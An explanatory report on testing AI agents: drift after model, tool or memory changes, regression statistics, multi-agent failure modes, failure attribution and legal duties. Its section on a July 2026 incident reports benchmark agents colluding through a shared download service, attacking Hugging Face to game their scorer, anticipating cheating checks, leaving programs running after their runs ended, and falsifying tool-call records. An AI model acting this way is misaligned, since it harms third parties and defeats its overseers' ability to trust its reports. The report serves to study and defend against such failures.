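If a review costs $4, a wrong refund loses $200 and reviewers catch every wrong refund, the agent should escalate any case with more than a 2% chance of error. If tired reviewers catch only half of the wrong refunds, the threshold rises to 4%.

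## Whether test results stay valid after a system changes

To set a sensible escalation threshold, a shop must know how often its agent gets refunds wrong. It learns this by testing the agent with a particular model, scaffold, set of tools, memory and environment. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. When a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, they want the operator to record the change and retest whatever it affects, because the old results may no longer apply.

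Drift is a change over time in an agent's behaviour or surroundings that can make earlier test results out of date. It isn't always for the worse, but an operator who doesn't know about it is relying on results from before the change.

### Five sources of change

The most obvious change is a new model version. The new model might follow the refund rules better than the old one but treat fewer cases as unusual, and so escalate too few.

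An update to a tool can change its output format or, more dangerously, what the same call does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server, which agents use to manage code on the site. If an agent creates a repository without specifying whether it is private, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that correctly relies on the newer default will publish private code if an older server handles the call. In other tools, behaviour changed between versions while the description given to the agent stayed the same, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the change.

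An agent's memory can contain notes that are false, outdated or planted by an attacker. Suppose the refund agent has stored a note that the payment tool takes amounts in dollars. If the tool switches to cents, a customer owed 40 dollars gets 40 cents. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such notes will accumulate unless developers record tool versions alongside them, which developers rarely do.

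An agent's success rate can change with its workload, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a refund agent handles 95% of simple requests correctly and 70% of disputed ones. If 10% of requests are disputed, its overall success rate is 92.5%. If that share rises to 40% after Christmas, the rate falls to 85%.

Benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because models may learn the answers during training. This was one reason OpenAI stopped quoting scores on SWE-bench Verified. A shop's own tests can become outdated too. If the test database gives the kettle a fixed delivery date of 1 March and the agent reads today's date, the order will be outside the 30-day return window by mid-April. An agent that correctly refuses the refund will then fail a test that expects it to grant one.

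### Measured drift

Companies that rent a model over the internet may not learn when it changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the service hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over two successive windows of 24 readings. Checking one service every hour in this way would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

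The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, which is about 0.86 per service per year of monitoring. They found none on OpenAI's 19 services. Of the four providers they mention contacting, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

This is good evidence that model services change without notice, but it doesn't show that any agent got worse. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one suspected change was probably just a superficial difference in how the service converts tokens to text. The method also works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts where even a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the replies.

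Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, measured drift in an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 real interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a checklist that included interruptions, delays and frozen video.

The agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, but its raw average scores barely moved because a second reviewer, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewer's strictness from the agent's improvement only because the two reviewers' work overlapped. A team that changes its model judge and its agent together should have the new judge regrade some of the old runs so that it can separate the two effects.

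The firm released three updates during the study. Around the first, in April, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures also rose by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording software may explain some of those failures. The largest jump in the score came in late May, seven weeks after the first update, and no logged production change explains it. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, or the supplier may have changed the model without changing its version name. The share of interviews for software jobs had also risen, from 17% in March to 27% in May.

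Zhang and Esposito used this unexplained movement to estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. Let $P$ be the variance of the score estimate just after an evaluation, and $q$ the variance that unexplained drift adds each week. After $h$ weeks the standard deviation is $\sqrt{P+qh}$. It reaches the size of a change that matters, $D$, when

$$h = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

For this agent, $q$ was $0.086^2$, or about 0.0074, and the published forecasts imply that $P$ was about 0.003. If $D$ is 0.20, the size of the April change, the evidence lasts about five weeks, after which the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. The 95% interval for this estimate is 1 to 21 weeks, and the formula assumes gradual drift, but this agent's score moved mainly in a few jumps. The method is therefore more useful to other operators than the five-week figure.

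### Invented changes and simulated drift

In other experiments, researchers test real models on changes they invented. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, edited tool descriptions, renamed parameters and added distracting tools similar to the right one. They tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on two sets of tool-calling tasks. The changes turned correct calls into wrong ones on 22 of 300 tasks in one set and 45 of 200 in the other. The distracting tools caused most of the observed damage.

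The researchers then added software that checks each call against the current tool definition and sends the model a list of errors. This recovered 19 of the 22 lost tasks and 33 of the 45, while simply letting the model try again helped little. The software can't catch a call that is valid in form but wrong in substance, though only two of the 67 lost tasks involved such a call. The results come from a single small model, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current leading models.

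The most dramatic figures on long use come from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), where groups of agents completed 87.3% of tasks when stable and 50.6% after they had drifted. All 847 workflows were simulated, and so were the labels for correct work. The figures show how much drift could reduce task completion under the simulation's assumptions, but they don't measure how often real agents drift. Mirto and colleagues give this work too much weight by citing it among studies that show agents degrading over repeated interaction.

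In the same simulation, Rath found that regularly condensing the agents' histories cut drift by 52%, and that systems with a separate long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability score. These are hypotheses to test on real agents. A tester could run the refund agent on the same requests with an empty memory, with a copy of its memory saved at release, and with its current memory. If everything else is the same and each condition has enough runs, a clear difference in the results must come from memory.

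### Regression testing when results vary

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to see whether anything got worse. In ordinary software, a single test that used to pass and now fails usually shows a problem. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, testers have to compare success rates instead.

The possible verdicts in *AgentAssay* are pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200, the interval starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

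To compare two versions, a tester first chooses the drop $\delta$ that the test should detect. If the old success rate is $p_b$ and the rate after the drop is $p_c$, the number of runs needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)]}{\delta^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the drop, and each $z$ is the matching point on the normal curve.

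Suppose the refund agent handles about 90% of requests properly, and the shop plans to replace its model. The shop wants a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula gives 215 runs per version. The shop draws 215 past requests for each version and runs each request once. The old agent gets 194 right (90.2%) and the new one 176 (81.9%). The drop is 8.4 percentage points, with a standard error of

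$$\sqrt{\frac{0.902\times0.098}{215}+\frac{0.819\times0.181}{215}} \approx 0.033$$

The 95% interval for the drop is therefore about 1.9 to 14.9 points. The new agent is very probably worse, but the shop doesn't know whether it is slightly worse or much worse. If the two versions had handled only 50 requests each and got 45 and 41 right, the interval would have run from a gain of 5.5 points to a loss of 21.5.

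The larger test would still be inconclusive under *AgentAssay*'s rule, because a "fail" also requires the observed drop to be at least $\delta$, here ten points. If the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will be smaller than that about half the time, so the rule would catch only about half of such regressions instead of the promised 90%. The shop could set a lower minimum, such as five points. With 215 runs, that minimum wouldn't affect the result, because a drop must reach about 5.6 points to be statistically clear anyway.

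It's better to give both versions the same requests. Suppose 24 of the 215 requests go from right to wrong and six go from wrong to right. The net loss is again 18 requests, but the interval narrows to between 3.5 and 13.2 points, because neither version can get harder requests by chance. The shop should also rerun the old version instead of using last month's score, in case the model service or the judge has changed since.

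A sequential test can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To decide between success rates of 90% and 80%, the tester keeps a running total, adding 0.69 for each failure and subtracting 0.12 for each success. With the same error rates as before, the agent fails if the total reaches 2.89 and passes if it falls to −2.25. Five failures in a row at the start would fail the agent, and 20 successes in a row would pass it. The test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length. It checks the new agent against a fixed standard, so it doesn't replace a comparison with the old one.

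Testers should compare trajectories as well as outcomes. *AgentAssay* converts each run into a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and output structure, then tests whether these differ between the old and new versions. In its experiments, this method detected 86% of behavioural changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. But a different trajectory may be just as good, so a detected difference is a reason to read the runs. A rise in rule violations is stronger evidence of a regression.

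Fixed checklists can miss a regression. When a pre-release version of micro1's interviewing agent got worse, its average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely changed. Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend keeping an overall rating alongside the checklist.

### Setting an alarm

Continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold than a single comparison. An hourly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would average more than one false alarm a day. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. The first condition prevents alarms on services that always fluctuate a lot, and the second prevents alarms about trivial shifts on very steady ones. Such a high threshold will miss small changes, which a team can accept from a cheap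 hourly check if it also runs a full regression test periodically.

### Evidence freshness

Mirto and colleagues define evidence freshness as how old evidence is and whether it is still valid for the claim it supports. The term covers both test results and the data an agent uses in a single decision. For data, they measure the time between the last update and the decision.

The paper illustrates this with an invented clinical example. A patient recovering from surgery reports a new symptom. The agent retrieves a kidney function blood test that is 105 minutes old, but the hospital's policy requires results no more than 60 minutes old for decisions about medication. A monitor blocks the agent until it gets a newer result. The 60-minute limit is not a medical recommendation.

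If nothing blocked the agent in this example, it would classify the symptom as routine, though it would classify a reworded message differently. It would then draft advice on changing the medication without alerting the staff, and record the case in memory as resolved without noting which data it used. Updating the blood test would not have fixed the failure to alert anyone. The memory entry could also mislead the agent the next time the patient writes.

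Recent data can still be wrong, since a laboratory might mix up two samples and return another patient's result within minutes. A date of birth can remain correct for decades, so time limits have to suit the kind of data. Timestamps can also be misleading. If the laboratory's software began recording when it posted a result instead of when a nurse took the sample, old blood tests would look recent and the monitor would let them through. A change to the software that supplies the timestamps should therefore prompt retesting.

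### When to retest, and how much

Revalidation means repeating some or all tests because a change has weakened the earlier evidence. A revalidation trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that makes this necessary. For the refund agent, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | What to retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything, including safety tests | The model affects every decision |
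| A tool changes its output or defaults | The tool itself, then every task that uses it | The agent may misread a result or rely on an old default |
| A new tool | The new tool and tasks that use similar ones | The agent may choose the wrong tool |
| New refund policy | Tasks affected by the new rule, with corrected answers | The old answers may be wrong |
| Much more stored memory | A sample of tasks, with and without the memory | Old notes may mislead the agent |
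| Different mix of requests | New tasks based on recent requests | The old tasks no longer represent the work |
| An alarm, or several weeks without a test | A sample of all tasks | Something may have changed without anyone knowing |

Rerunning every test after each change is the safest policy, but it can be expensive. *AgentAssay* gives the example of 50 test scenarios with 100 runs each. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. A team that updates its agent several times a day can't afford that after every update.

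One compromise is a small, fixed set of tests that runs after every important change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building this set from the main tasks and past failures. It should run whenever the model version, the prompts, the method of ranking retrieved documents or a large part of the documents changes.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that turns recorded failures into cheaper tests. The software replays some of the recorded model replies and tool results and runs new code for the rest. In trials on six failures, all the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on harmless changes, though the model calls were simulated. This method suits changes to the scaffold, but replaying an old model's replies can't show what a new model would do.

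Testers can save more work by choosing tests that match the change. Kim and Kang's system checks whether a new release of a tool would change what a particular call does. In one comparison, it completed three waiting calls that would still create private repositories and blocked three that would now create public ones. Refusing every call after the update would have blocked all six, while approving the whole release would have allowed all six. The test is small, but it shows why the effect of a change may have to be judged call by call.

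Choosing tests this way is risky because a change can affect parts of the system that nobody edited. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, the most harmful edit added new tools and left the existing ones unchanged. A tester who checked only the new tools would have missed the damage.

Grouping test results by type of request can reveal damage to one type that barely affects the overall score. If refunds for gifts make up 4% of the shop's tests and success on them falls from 90% to 40%, the overall score drops by only two points. *CASPER* (2026) uses groups of related cases on which the system should perform uniformly, and prioritizes the groups that a change is likely to affect.

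The full set of tests seems worth running for a new model, because nobody can predict which behaviour will change. After a change to one tool, the fixed set and the tasks that use that tool or similar ones will usually be enough. But testers can match tests to a change only if they know about it. The production record had no entry for the interviewing agent's largest jump, so a firm that tested only after logged updates would have missed it. Testers therefore need to test a sample of all the agent's work regularly, even when nothing appears to have changed.

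## Testing groups of interacting agents

A company can split a job among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with five: one reads the customer's request, one verifies identity, one looks up the order, one decides what to refund, and one pays. The shop tests each agent separately and finds that each does its job properly 95% of the time. These results don't show how often the five together will handle a refund properly.

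### Five agents at 95% each

If a refund succeeds only when all five agents do their jobs, and their failures are independent, the group succeeds with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The failures may not be independent. If all five agents run on the same model, they may fail on the same requests, such as those in a language the model handles badly. In the extreme case, they all fail on the same 5% of requests, and the group succeeds on 95%. At the other extreme, no two agents ever fail on the same request, so the group fails on 25% of requests and succeeds on 75%.

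The group can do worse than 75% if agents are less reliable in it than they were when tested alone. In the individual tests, each agent worked from clean input prepared by a tester, but in the group it works from whatever the previous agent wrote. The lookup agent might report the right price but omit that the customer paid half of it with a voucher. That output could pass the lookup agent's own test, but the next agent would then refund too much. If every handover lowers the next agent's reliability to 90%, the group's success rate falls to $0.95 \times 0.9^4$, or about 62%.

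Checking works in the other direction. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a group as $n$ agents that make errors independently with probability $p$, plus a central checker that catches a share $d$ of the errors. If the checker fixes everything it catches and adds no errors of its own, the group succeeds with probability

$$\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If five agents work in a chain and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 77% of the time. A checker that catches 80% of errors raises that to 95%, while one that catches 20% raises it only to 82%. A checker built on the same model as the agents may miss the same errors they do, so sharing a model can weaken the checks as well as make the agents' failures coincide.

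Having agents check each other's work can do harm. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's probability estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. It also describes a chain of agents that produced a confident estimate because later agents never verified that earlier ones had found real evidence.

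### What testers measure in a group

Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed, which is why *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. The refund agent and the damage-compensation agent that both pay for the same kettle are an example. A tester therefore has to run the group together and measure things that don't exist for a single agent:

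| Measure | A test in the shop |
|---|---|
| Coordination success | Count the requests that the group handles properly, and compare with one agent on the same budget |
| Conflict | Look for incompatible actions, such as one agent refusing a refund while another promises it |
| Deadlock | Count runs in which agents wait for each other until time runs out |
| Duplicated action | Count payments per order |
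| Spread of an injected error | Change a price in one agent's message and see how often the wrong sum reaches the payment tool |
| Leakage between agents | Put an invented private detail in one agent's records and search for it in the other agents' messages |

A leakage test should also check that agents share what other agents need, because an agent that shares nothing will never leak. Leakage matters most when the agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies such teams, where each agent has private information and the same act can serve one side and harm the other. For example, if the shop's agent negotiates with a courier's agent, revealing the highest price the shop would pay helps only the courier.

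### MAST and the ways groups fail

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is a widely used list of the ways groups of agents fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by having human experts read the records of 150 runs. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without fixed categories and gradually group their observations. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

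Annotators then labelled runs independently to see whether they would apply the list in the same way. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The annotators reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had discussed and refined the definitions together, so newcomers would probably agree less.

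A language model then labelled 1,642 runs from seven systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) gives the model's accuracy against the experts as 94%, with a kappa of 0.77. The two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. The labelled failures broke down as follows:

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
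| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (16%), not knowing when to stop (12%), disobeying the task's instructions (12%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for missing information (7%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%), checking too little or not at all (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

Several of the most common failures, such as repeating a step, can also happen to an agent working alone, so the list doesn't isolate the harm that interaction causes. How often each failure occurs also depends heavily on the systems and tasks. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to agents that consult a stronger model and found that they often ignored its advice on SWE-bench coding tasks, but much less often on τ²-bench customer-service tasks.

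*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same categories to three small open models. Coordination failures appeared in 67.8% of conversations, and training the models to share information lowered this only to 62.0%. Design failures stayed at about 88%. These are shares of conversations, each of which can contain several failures, so they aren't comparable with the shares in the table.

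MAST also misses some failures that arise only when agents have separate owners or private information, because Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes these failures. Finding rare failures also takes more data. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed kinds of failure. Random samples of 50 runs included every broad category but only 81% of the detailed kinds, while samples of 500 included 95%. A shop could therefore learn its group's main weaknesses from about 50 failed runs, but it might miss an unusual one.

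Experts don't always agree as well as they did on MAST. When experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) judged whether agents had confirmed shared facts before relying on them, their agreement was only 0.40 on a version of kappa for several annotators.

### Scoring teamwork with MultiAgentBench

*MultiAgentBench* (2025) tries to score the teamwork as well as the result. Its six kinds of task include writing research proposals, building in the game Minecraft, bargaining over resources and playing Werewolf, a game of deception. A language model watches each run, notes which milestones the group reaches, and records which agents contributed. If agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ of $M$ milestones, the score for a group of $N$ agents is

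$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{n_j}{M}$$

Another model rates communication and planning on five-point scales, and the coordination score is the average of the two ratings. A separate score measures the quality of the final work.

The milestone score can penalise a sensible division of labour. If five agents each reach a different two of ten milestones, they complete the whole job but score 0.2, while a single agent that reached all ten would score 1. A group can also earn a high coordination score by communicating well and still make the wrong decision. The score for the final work therefore matters most to an operator.

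The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that planning raised milestone achievement by 3%, direct communication between agents worked well, and adding agents sometimes made results worse. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score, so these results are dated.

*MAC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can manage tasks that depend on each other and compete for shared resources. Its 48 tasks cover business operations and software engineering. It compares four multi-agent systems with a single agent that has the same instructions and tools. Each system attempts each task once with each model. If a system completes half the tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so only large differences between systems would be convincing.

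### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough comparison of groups with single agents. They tested nine models in five arrangements on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. Tools and prompts were the same throughout, and a group had the same total number of reasoning steps as a single agent.

In the independent arrangement, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised one, a coordinator hands out work and checks the results. Decentralised agents debate with each other, and the hybrid arrangement combines a coordinator with some direct contact. The changes below are relative to the single agent, so +81% on financial analysis means that success rose from 35% to 63%:

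| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did well on financial analysis because different agents could study a company's news, filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps, but the groups split this into artificial subtasks and used up their budget on messages.

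Kim and colleagues derive a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule is rough, since decentralised groups did 6% better on office tasks, where the single agent was already well above 45%, and centralised groups did 19% worse on command-line work, where it was below. The statistical model behind the rule picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but it explains only 37% of the variation in scores. A much simpler model using only capability, number of tools and number of agents explains 36%.

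The study is often quoted for its finding that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These numbers come from an analysis of the tokens in each run and estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often a group fails. Independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

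Another effect weakened when the study grew from four benchmarks to six. On the original four, coordination overhead seemed to hurt groups more on tasks with many tools, but across all six this effect was no longer statistically significant. The two added benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so their individual results are imprecise. The study's fixed budget also may not match practice, because a company that uses five agents may be willing to pay for more computation than one agent would use. It makes sense for the shop to test its five agents against one good agent before assuming that the split helps.

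### Finding the agent and step at fault

When a group of agents fails, testers have to find the step where it went wrong. Suppose the lookup agent opens the wrong order at step 3, the deciding agent approves a refund at step 5, and the paying agent sends 90 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle at step 8. The mistake at step 3 caused the overpayment, but the damage doesn't appear until step 8. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without an error message, which can make the failure itself hard to notice.

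Failure attribution is the task of identifying the responsible agent and step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a definition based on what would have happened otherwise. Keep everything before step $t$, correct that step, and run the group again from there. If the run now succeeds, step $t$ was a decisive error, and the cause is the earliest one:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\}$$

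This definition is hard to apply because agents vary from run to run. A new attempt may succeed by luck, so a tester needs several reruns to be sure. The earliest error also may not be the best one to fix. The deciding agent could have caught the wrong order at step 5, and a check there might prevent many other mistakes.

The usual benchmark for attributing failures is Who&When, which *FALAT* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs from 127 systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and step. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right agent. Step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step, which is harder because one agent may act many times. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found step accuracy much lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared.

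According to Jin and colleagues, methods that work only from the record of a run still have trouble distinguishing the original mistake from its later effects. Their method, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, feeds the record through an open model and ranks the steps using the model's internal activations. It beat the best competing method by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When.

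Scoring these methods is difficult too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), human experts often disagreed about which step caused a failure, and repeated answers from one model disagreed in a similar way. *DeFA* (2026) therefore also gives credit for answers within one or three steps of the labelled step. Who&When is also becoming outdated, because GPT-4o produced all its runs, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out. A newer version, Who&When Pro, includes errors that researchers planted. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove leftover information that revealed where the planted errors were.

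Because even experts disagree, a team shouldn't rely on an automatic method alone to decide which agent to change. It can use the method to list a few suspicious steps, then correct each one and rerun the group several times.

### Contracts, stress tests and action limits

The cause of a failure is easier to find if the software checks each step as it happens. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, March 2026) proposes a way to do this. The software records every message, tool call, memory change and handover, including who acted, in what role, on what evidence and with what result. A program can then check these records against rules called contracts, which apply either to one record or to the whole run. A contract might require a verification step shortly before any payment, for instance. When a run breaks a contract, the records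 show which step broke it first.

One contract is meant to catch deadlock. It adds up the unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and raises an alarm if the total doesn't fall within a set number of steps. This would catch two agents waiting for each other forever, but it would also falsely flag a group that is properly waiting for a person's approval. It could miss a group that keeps opening and closing a subtask without making progress, because the total falls each time the subtask closes.

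To measure how errors spread, the framework splits the final answer into separate claims and checks whether recorded evidence supports each one. It then calculates the share of claims that lack support and that later steps relied on. If the shop's group makes ten claims, and one is an unsupported price that the paying agent used, the result is 0.1.

The stress tests search for the smallest disturbance that makes the group break a contract:

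$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \text{cost}(\delta) \quad \text{such that the run breaks at least one contract}$$

A disturbance $\delta$ might reword a request, delay a tool or plant a false note in shared memory. Its magnitude depends on how much text it changes, how many faults it injects and how severe those faults are. The software stores each successful disturbance so that testers can replay it after an update. Separate tests inject ordinary faults and check that the group detects each one and responds within a set number of steps.

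The framework also limits what each agent may do. Only the paying agent would have access to the payment tool, and software would allow, rewrite or block each call. If a planted instruction took over the lookup agent, that agent couldn't send money itself, though it could mislead the paying agent.

Paduraru and colleagues defined the contracts, searches and scores, and left the experiments for later work. Their proposal is a useful list of what to record and test, but there is no evidence yet of how many failures it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

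### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but agents in the test formed a group that nobody had planned. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

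The agents all downloaded software through one shared service, which did not keep their activity separate. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

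Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets have this fault. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They also expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check transcripts, and the agents could have cheated successfully much earlier with an answer they had already worked out.

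The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of them on. Agents created mailboxes, rules for managing shared files, and eventually digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. Coordination sometimes failed, for example when agents ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the results would be useful.

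A test of one agent at a time could have revealed a willingness to cheat on an impossible task, but it would have missed much of the rest:

- An agent working alone receives no requests from other agents, so the test can't show whether it would follow them into an attack.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In an individual score, this looks like an ordinary failure.
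- Agents left behind small programs that reported on the scoring process after their own runs had ended. A lone agent could never have used that information.

METR concludes that the agents reached some milestones that even very long-lived individual agents probably could not have reached. The conclusion is strongest for experiments that needed a second agent to receive the results. METR acknowledges that it would need further tests for the others, and it is unsure how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

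The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often accepted the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack; the rest of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls, though the cases METR found were small tests. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more certain than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did.

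Before a large run, a tester can check whether agents have a hidden way to reach each other by placing a unique marker in one agent's environment and trying to find it from another's. Shared download services and caches need this check as much as the network does. Testers should also compare how agents behave alone and with peers, and search for links across transcripts instead of grading each transcript separately.

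### From guarantees about agents to a guarantee about the group

Engineers have a method for drawing sound conclusions about a whole system from its parts, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a contract of the kind that Xiao and colleagues use for single agents, stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. In the simplest form, the rule is

$$\frac{\langle \text{true} \rangle\; M_1\; \langle A \rangle \qquad\quad \langle A \rangle\; M_2\; \langle G \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\; M_1 \parallel M_2\; \langle G \rangle}$$

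Above the line, component $M_1$ guarantees $A$ without assuming anything, and $M_2$ guarantees $G$ as long as $A$ holds. Below the line, $M_1$ and $M_2$ running together guarantee $G$. Suppose the identity agent guarantees that it marks a customer as verified only after the identity tool confirms them. If the paying agent assumes this and guarantees that it pays only customers marked as verified, the pair will never pay an unverified customer.

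Test results can take the place of proofs, but they only limit how often the pair fails. If the identity agent breaks its guarantee in at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of runs, and the paying agent breaks its guarantee in at most a share $\varepsilon_2$ when the assumption holds, the pair fails in at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of runs. This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent. For five agents that each fail in at most 5% of runs, it gives a success rate of at least 75%, the lower of the two extremes for the shop's chain. But each agent's 5% must hold for the messages it will really receive from the others, and testing it on messages the tester wrote doesn't establish that.

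Contracts that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose the paying agent's contract requires it to pay once the deciding agent closes the case, and the deciding agent's contract requires it to close the case once the payment has gone through. If each agent waits for the other, both meet their contracts but the customer is never paid.

Free-form language makes the method much harder to apply. A program can check that a message contains a customer number and the result of an identity check, but it can't reliably determine what "Ana seems fine to me" guarantees. The paying agent might take it as proof of identity when the sender meant only that Ana was polite. A message can also include an instruction or a confident tone that no contract covers, and a new model may interpret the same words differently.

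The shop can avoid part of the problem by using fixed fields for anything that leads to a payment. The identity tool would write the customer number and the time of the check directly into a record, and the payment gate would read only that record, regardless of the agents' messages to each other. The shop could then prove that no payment goes out without a check.

The proof would require identifying every way one agent can affect another. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no contact, but a service for downloading software connected them.

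## Turning legal duties and standards into tests

The refund agent must follow the law as well as the shop's rules. Legislators write laws for officials and courts to interpret, so a tester can't run them directly as tests. Turning a legal duty into a test takes five steps: find the legal text, write a requirement for this agent, choose a test or log that shows whether the agent meets it, set a pass condition, and keep a record that someone else can check.

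Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. The shop might turn this duty into a requirement that the agent say it is an AI system in its first message and never deny it. The tester starts 300 conversations, including some in which the customer asks for a real person. The agent passes if it follows the requirement in all 300, and the shop keeps the transcripts along with the versions of the model and instructions. The shop chose everything except the legal duty, and a court might disagree with its choices.

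### What applies in December 2026

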